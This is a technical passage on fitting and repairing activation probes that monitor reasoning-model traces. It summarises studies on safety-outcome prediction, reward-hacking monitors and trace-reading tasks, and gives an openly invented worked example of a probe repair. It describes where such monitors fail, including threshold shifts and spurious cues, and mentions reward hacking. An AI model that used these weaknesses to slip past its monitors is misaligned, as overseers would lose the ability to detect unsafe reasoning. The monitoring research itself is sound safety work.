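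To find out why a refit helped, the tester can fit a new probe in each of the four cells, using the same requests and number of examples, and test all four on held-out requests in D. If the probe from A works, the original probe was poorly fitted. If only the probes from B and D work, training probably moved the direction. If only the probes from C and D work, the text is the more likely cause. If only the probe from D works, the reasoning model may encode the concept differently in traces, or self-written text may matter.

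### Probes fitted on traces

Three studies show how well probes can work when fitted on the texts they are meant to read. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, predicted whether a reasoning model would answer a harmful request safely. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer from there, and labelled the answer with a benchmark's classifier. Their linear probe used last-layer activations from the end of each sentence, reduced to 50 principal components.

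The table gives their results on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, with 500-token traces. Each text column shows the best result among a fine-tuned text classifier, GPT-4.1-nano and the benchmark's harmfulness classifier. PR-AUC measures how well a detector ranks the safe answers above the unsafe ones. The s1.1 models are fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning samples from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Probe F1 | Best text F1 | Probe PR-AUC | Best text PR-AUC |
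|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe had the highest F1 for all five models, but it clearly ranked answers best for only two. For the distilled Llama, the text classifier ranked the answers better than the probe did, so some of the probe's advantage in F1 may come from a better threshold. When trained on 100 examples, the probe also had a higher F1 than GPT-4.1 and graduate students on 60 test examples.

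A probe fitted on complete traces also worked on partial ones. For s1.1-7B, its F1 rose steadily from about 50 before the first sentence to between 75 and 80 at the end. It also did better than probes fitted specifically to predict the outcome from a partial trace. With thinking budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens, its F1 stayed near 70 as the traces grew longer.

Chan and colleagues fitted a new probe for each model, so their results support refitting probes rather than reusing them. Their models were also fine-tuned on reasoning data without further safety training. A later model that has learned to reason about safety may reach its decision at another point in the trace, or encode it differently.

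#### Reward hacking during generation

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested a monitor on model versions absent from its training data. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The researchers fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families with adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They trained one adapter on ordinary instructions, one on examples of reward hacking, and four on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples.

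The monitor was trained only on the two unmixed adapters. It converts each activation into sparse features, applies a linear classifier, and averages the results over tokens and layers. On the mixed adapters, its F1 against GPT-4o's judgement of the answers was 0.76 to 0.95. These scores are for direct answers, without a reasoning trace.

In the study's traces of 64 to 512 tokens, the monitor's score started high and fell in Llama, rose towards the end in Qwen, and followed a pattern that depended on the mixture in Falcon. These curves are hard to interpret because the training labels recorded only which adapter had written the text, not where hacking occurred. The monitor may partly be detecting the adapter. If three quarters of an adapter's answers are hacks, flagging all its answers gives an F1 of 0.86.

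The monitor transferred to new adapters, but these were trained on mixtures of the same two kinds of data. It is still unknown whether it would work after reasoning RL or on traces of thousands of tokens.

#### Nine trace-reading tasks

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to test methods for analysing traces, most of them using traces from Qwen3-32B. They compared probes with word counts and with GPT-5.2 reading the text, and tested them on data that differed from the training data. For yes/no tasks, their main score multiplies the share of positives a method flags by the share of negatives it leaves unflagged. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything or nothing scores 0.

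| Task | Main result on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop thinking within 100 tokens? | all probes had an AUC above 0.90; GPT-5.2 did worse than chance |
| Will Gemma 3 27B use a command to delete itself? | linear probes and probes on sparse features did best |
| Will the model report more or less confidence than usual? | no method did much better than chance |
| Did the user's opinion sway the answer? | probes and GPT-5.2 fell to chance; word counts fell least |
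| Did a professor's hint sway the answer? | attention probes scored 0.67, word counts 0.40 |
| Is this answer unusual for the question? | most methods were near chance |
| Is this trace unusually long for the question? | GPT-5.2 and attention probes did best |
| How uncertain is the model's current answer? | every method did worse than predicting the average |
| Which sentences should a shortened trace keep? | no method did well; probes did not take part |

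Some of these failures came from thresholds, which the researchers set on validation data and then froze. The attention probe for reported confidence scored almost zero on unfamiliar data, although its AUC was 0.6. Linear probes for the effect of a user's opinion scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas but dropped to chance on judgements about sarcasm, while their AUC fell less. Even a probe fitted on traces may therefore need a new threshold when the subject changes.

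A probe can also easily succeed on these tasks for the wrong reason. Traces tend to be longer when the model is about to stop, so the researchers balanced the two classes within each 500-token band of length. On the task about the effect of a user's opinion, a baseline that used only the model's uncertainty about its answer reached an AUC of 0.83 on unfamiliar data, so a probe that works on this task may be detecting uncertainty instead of deference.

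Some test sets were small; the one for the first task had 58 examples. Each task used text from a single model, so the results cover changes of subject but not of model. Ivanova and colleagues note that the findings may not transfer to other models.

### From a failed probe to a repair

The figures in this example are invented. A team has a harmful-request probe for a base model and wants to use it on the traces of a reasoning model trained from that base with RL. The probe needs to catch at least half of the harmful requests with 5% false alarms.

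The team collects traces for 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. It uses half of each class to choose a repair and reserves the rest for the final test. It collects traces for another 1,000 harmless requests, using 500 to set thresholds and 500 for the final test. No request appears in more than one set.

The frozen probe has an AUC of 0.92 in A, 0.91 in B, 0.71 in C and 0.70 in D. The new weights barely lower the AUC on short text, so the text is the likely cause of the larger drop in C and D. The team then tries the repairs in order and keeps each change that helps. It cross-validates the refits within the first 300 requests. The catch rates assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

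| Repair | AUC in D | Harmful traces caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | 0.70 | 18% |
| Means subtracted by position | 0.73 | 22% |
| Highest mean of any 64-token window | 0.86 | 45% |
| Probe re-expressed in the new model | 0.86 | 45% |
| Refit on traces read by the base model | 0.89 | 54% |
| Refit on the reasoning model's own traces | 0.90 | 57% |

The new threshold isn't enough because the ranking also got worse. Changing the pooling recovers most of the loss, so the old weights still detect the concept in parts of the trace. Re-expressing the probe makes no difference, as the good result in B suggested. Both refits reach the target, and the 0.01 difference between them is too small to matter with 150 traces in each class. The team chooses the probe fitted in the base model because it can try the same weights on the next successor.

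This choice doesn't show that the concept direction moved. The class-mean directions in A and C have a cosine of 0.95 after correction for sampling noise. More likely, the new weights make the probe insensitive to variations in style that the short prompts did not contain. A word-count classifier trained on the same traces reaches an AUC of 0.80, so the probe seems to detect more than vocabulary.

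The team now fixes every setting and runs the probe once on the locked traces. The AUC is 0.87, and the probe catches 52% of harmful traces and flags 6% of harmless ones. A small drop is normal after choosing the best of several repairs. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 44% to 60%, so the probe may or may not meet the target. To test another repair, the team will need new held-out traces.

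The team should report:

- the exact model checkpoints, layer, tokens, pooling rule and chat format
- what the label describes and how the team checked it
- the lengths of the traces and any limit at which they were cut off
- the frozen probe's AUC in all four cells, with intervals
- every repair it tried, including those that failed, and the data each one used
- the final AUC, miss rate and false-alarm rate, overall and by trace length
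- the results of a text-only classifier with the same training traces
- the false-alarm rate on harmless traces that discuss dangerous subjects
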